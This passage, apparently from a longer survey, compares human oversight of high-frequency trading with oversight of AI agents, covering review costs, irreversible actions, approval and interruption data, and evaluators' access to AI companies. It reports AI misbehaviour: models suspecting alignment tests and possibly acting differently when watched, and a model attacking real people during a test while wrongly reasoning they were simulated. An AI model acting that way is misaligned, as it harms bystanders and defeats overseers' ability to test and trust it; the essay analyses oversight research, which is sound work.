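*From Firms to Computation* (2025) goes further and offers trading firms as a model for governing AI. It reports that firms with transparent internal oversight suffer fewer "flash crash" events. It supports this with a sentence from a legal article proposing closer regulation of the largest high-frequency traders, not with a count of crashes. A flash crash also happens to a market, so it is hard to see how anyone would calculate a rate for each firm. If data did support the claim, it would be the most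 useful finding in the field, because hardly anyone has managed to test whether oversight works.

### Will competition remove the reviewer?

The most important argument for drawing conclusions about AI agents from trading is about competition. Trading firms once had a person approve every order, but competition on speed and cost ended this practice. On this view, competition will also lead companies to stop having people review an agent's plan before it acts. The argument has four premises, and only one depends much on fieldwork.

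| Premise | Main evidence | Does it rest on ethnography? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action takes time and costs money | Simple arithmetic, such as the SEC's example of 1,000 orders a second | No |
| Firms that dropped approval took business from those that kept it, until most had dropped it | MacKenzie's interviews and documents, and what traders told Beunza and colleagues about their work | Largely |
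| Companies that use AI agents compete on speed and cost in the same way | Studies of those companies | No trading study can support it |
| No law, customer or costly accident will make review worth paying for | Forecasts about law and business | No, and the history of trading counts against it |

The fieldwork shows that human approval largely disappeared from the fastest trading, where slow traders lose the trade. It provides weaker evidence on whether competition alone was responsible, because firms that kept approval and then closed could not be interviewed. Approval also survived in some trading. The options traders at TradeCo were still arguing about individual bets in 2019, because good judgement earned them more than saving a millisecond would have.

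The later history of trading is also evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument. When people stopped approving orders, regulators required automatic checks and monitoring. This precedent supports a more modest forecast that companies will stop approving each action an AI agent takes and rely more on limits set in advance and on people who can step in.

A simple calculation shows when a company would keep a reviewer. Let *p* be the share of plans with a serious mistake, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of the review, including any delay. Review pays if

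*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

As an invented example, suppose that 2% of a coding agent's plans contain a mistake that would cost $2,000 to repair, and that a reviewer catches half of them. Each review then saves $20 on average. A review that takes five minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs about $8, so it is worth doing. If a better agent makes such mistakes in only 0.5% of its plans, the average saving falls to $5, and a sensible manager would stop the reviews. In high-frequency trading, the cost of a review includes the whole profit on the trade, because the opportunity is gone by the time anyone has read the order.

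So companies can stop reviewing agents' work because the agents get better, even without a race for speed. The reviewer may also get worse, because people who rarely find a mistake tend to stop looking hard. If *d* drops from a half to a fifth, the saving in the example is only $2. A company will also count only the losses it bears itself, so when an agent's mistakes mainly hurt strangers, it may drop a review that those strangers would gladly have paid for.

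*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) supports the premise about cost, noting that oversight can be expensive and can undermine an agent's main attraction, which is working by itself. That is a good reason to expect pressure on companies to reduce review, but it doesn't tell us how many will do so.

### Where the two settings differ

The most obvious difference between AI agents and trading algorithms is speed. A trading algorithm may have less than a millionth of a second to respond. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, usually worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By early January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes. A person can read a plan and object in that time, but is more likely to struggle to pay attention, especially with several agents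 at work. In this respect, the 711 warnings at Citigroup are a better guide to coding agents than anything at a high-frequency firm.

The comparison is much closer for AI agents that trade. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) analyses academic trading schemes built on large language models and finds that they lack controls already mandatory in algorithmic trading. It adds that no person can review a decision that has to be made within a second. ESMA defines algorithmic trading so broadly that a firm could hardly escape its duties by calling the algorithm an agent.

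Trading experience may not prepare a supervisor for everything AI trading agents do. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* describes research in which agents that learn by trial and error come to sustain cartel-like profits without any agreement or communication. A supervisor who watches one firm's screen for breached limits would see no sign of this.

How quickly errors become visible matters as much as speed. Trading firms track profit and loss continuously, and even Citigroup's error appeared on a risk system within minutes. Software is unusual in offering a similar check, because people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic makes this point about its own data and warns that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. If an agent leaves a clause out of a contract, nobody may notice until the parties have a dispute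 years later. Supervision that depends on noticing problems and then intervening will transfer badly to such work, however well it works for traders and programmers.

Stopping an agent can be cheaper than stopping an algorithm halfway through a trade, because a programmer can usually discard half-finished code and go back to the previous version. But nobody can call back an email to a customer. Anthropic classified 0.8% of its customers' agents' actions as apparently irreversible, which sounds negligible. If such actions were spread evenly, though, the chance that an agent would take at least one in a run of 100 actions would be

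1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Irreversible actions by AI agents are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so many agents never take one and others do little else. *Regulating AI Agents* gives related reasons to doubt that kill switches and rollbacks will always work for agents. A company should therefore have its reviewers check irreversible actions before agents take them. Trading firms could not focus their review this way because every completed trade is hard to undo.

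Trading algorithms also have a narrow job, and a firm can express most of its limits on them as prices, quantities and rates. A company can restrict an AI agent's spending, permissions and website access, but it is much harder to write a limit that blocks a bad plan within those restrictions. Findings about pre-trade controls therefore apply best to agents with narrow jobs.

The law also differs between trading and AI. European trading rules specify who has to do what. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that AI law has so far concentrated on making sure systems can be stopped, without a matching rule about when someone has to stop them. It also cites Green's study of 41 human oversight policies, which concluded that the policies legitimize algorithms by relying on a check that people cannot perform.

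Trading law has not completely solved this problem either, as the confusion at Knight showed. But an AI company could already copy Tyler Capital's written procedure without knowing how common such procedures are among traders.

### Systems that suspect a test

Current AI models often consider that they may be in a test, which trading algorithms are not known to do. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as its developers intend (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

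Drills are weaker evidence about AI agents than about trading software, because an agent may suspect that it is being tested and behave differently. Tyler Capital's simulated disaster may have been unrealistic in other ways, but the software did not behave better because it was being tested. If an AI agent obeys every order to stop during a drill, that may not show its developers how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

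Suspicion can also cause the opposite mistake. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at the institute, an earlier model called Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The belief that it was only a test therefore cannot fully explain its behaviour, and the reasoning a monitor reads may be a bad excuse.

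Souleles had to ask whether his presence changed how seven options traders behaved, but not whether it changed the scanner on their monitors. Anyone who studies the oversight of AI agents has to ask whether observation changes the behavior of both the agents and the people overseeing them.

### Watching people watch agents

Studies of traders are only indirect evidence of how people supervise AI agents, and better evidence has begun to appear. Anthropic's autonomy study covers millions of interactions with its agents. Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can turn on full auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with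 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop approving each action and start watching for trouble. Traders made the same change, but they were competing to be microseconds faster than their rivals, and Claude Code users are not. The users seem to have changed because they came to trust the agent or got tired of clicking. The forecast from trading may therefore turn out to be right about agents even though the reason behind it doesn't apply to them.

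The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Users this keen may have been more willing than others to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). In another 7% of cases, they had received enough help to continue on their own. An interruption therefore does not necessarily prevent harm, and these figures do not measure how many dangerous actions people caught or missed. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying conversations because of privacy rules.

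On Anthropic's wider service for software developers, 73% of agents' actions appeared to have some human involvement. The company treats this as an upper limit because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, so people seem least involved where mistakes are hardest to spot. One group of highly autonomous actions consisted of cryptocurrency trades, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades had happened.

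Despite these problems, the study uses logs to measure how often people step in, and its users did not have to volunteer for an interview. No ethnography of traders has done this. The results can support claims about how common intervention was with one company's products in early 2026, but not with other companies' agents, and later models may already have changed people's habits. Anthropic also sells the agent and uses the results to argue against laws that would require people to approve every action. That argument may well be sound, but a regulator should want the same figures from a source that has less to gain from them.

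A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are rubber-stamping requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests, but if only one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. To judge the reviewers, a researcher would have to plant some bad requests and count how many are approved.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but that "humans remain involved". According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the report found that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is good evidence that people were still involved in the work, but much weaker evidence of oversight, because someone can steer a change by typing one sentence and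 never look at the result. The other 12% might be trivial corrections, or they might include the changes that most needed a second look.

The company's account also depends on the occasion, as traders' accounts to interviewers can. The October report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's progress. Both statements could be true if AI helps a great deal with some tasks while others limit the overall pace. But a company also has reason to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in an interview about its fast releases.

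Usage figures also can't explain why people do what they do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of developers who use software agents, is closer in method to the trading studies. It criticizes most research on oversight for either testing people on artificial checking tasks or staying theoretical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current agents weaken the people who are supposed to oversee them, and that training could then reinforce the weakened oversight. That is a position paper, so its feedback loop is a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by studying agents, but more fieldwork with traders would not settle it.

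### Why direct evidence should usually win

An argument from trading needs everything that a direct study needs, and then it also needs the two settings to be alike in the ways that matter. Suppose that a finding about traders is 90% likely to be right, and that it carries over only if agents resemble trading algorithms in four respects. If each resemblance is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is

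0.9 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 37%

The conclusion could still be true for other reasons, but the trading evidence would do little to support it. A direct study with only a 60% chance of being right would be a better guide.

Direct evidence about AI agents should take precedence only on the questions it addresses. Anthropic's study has a great deal on ordinary interruptions but nothing comparable to the SEC's account of 45 minutes at Knight. Trading still has the richer record of rare disasters, and a company that runs agents would be foolish to ignore it. The company can use that record to decide what to test, such as whether staff read the alerts and whether an attempted repair could spread the fault. It has to find out for itself whether its own staff would do any better.

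### Closed doors at AI companies

Researchers who want to study oversight inside AI companies face much the same obstacles as Lange and Souleles. Some ethnographers have studied AI laboratories. Diana Forsythe studied builders of expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s, and Florian Jaton's *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021) follows computer scientists working on image processing. But both worked mainly in academic laboratories, which had less reason for secrecy than a company whose methods would be valuable to its rivals. We cannot learn from either's work who is allowed to stop an agent at Anthropic or Google today.

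The closest recent equivalent is work at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there in the summer and autumn of 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 person-weeks, against six weeks for Lange's longest visit to a trading firm. METR's staff also saw internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic calls this "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

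METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not how people supervise agents from day to day. But the terms of access would matter just as much for a study of supervision. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is much the same reason a trading firm would give for hiding its code.

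METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An ordinary confidentiality agreement leaves readers guessing about such gaps. A sociologist negotiating with a trading firm could ask for the same clause, and the firm would give up very little by agreeing.

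But the clause does not let anyone check the conclusions. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its reporting, and another team might have read the same documents differently.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it got free use of the company's models and will presumably want to be let in again, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms. Its findings suggest that this did not make it timid. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. As with Tyler Capital, findings unfavorable to the company deserve more weight than favorable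 ones.

Evidence from inside a company can also be weak. Anthropic's February risk report drew on a survey of staff about their use of the company's models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of answering them accurately. An engineer at an AI company can misjudge how much an agent helps, just as a trader can misjudge how often anyone overrides a limit.

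METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all agreed to take part. These four are among the largest AI developers and make up a much bigger share of their industry than seven trading firms do of theirs. Prevalence may therefore be easier to study in AI, if the companies keep taking part and answer the same questions.

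Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That would force disclosure from AI companies, as the SEC's powers did at Knight. For human oversight, the most useful records to demand would be logs of when staff tried to stop an agent, how long it took and what the agent did in the meantime.
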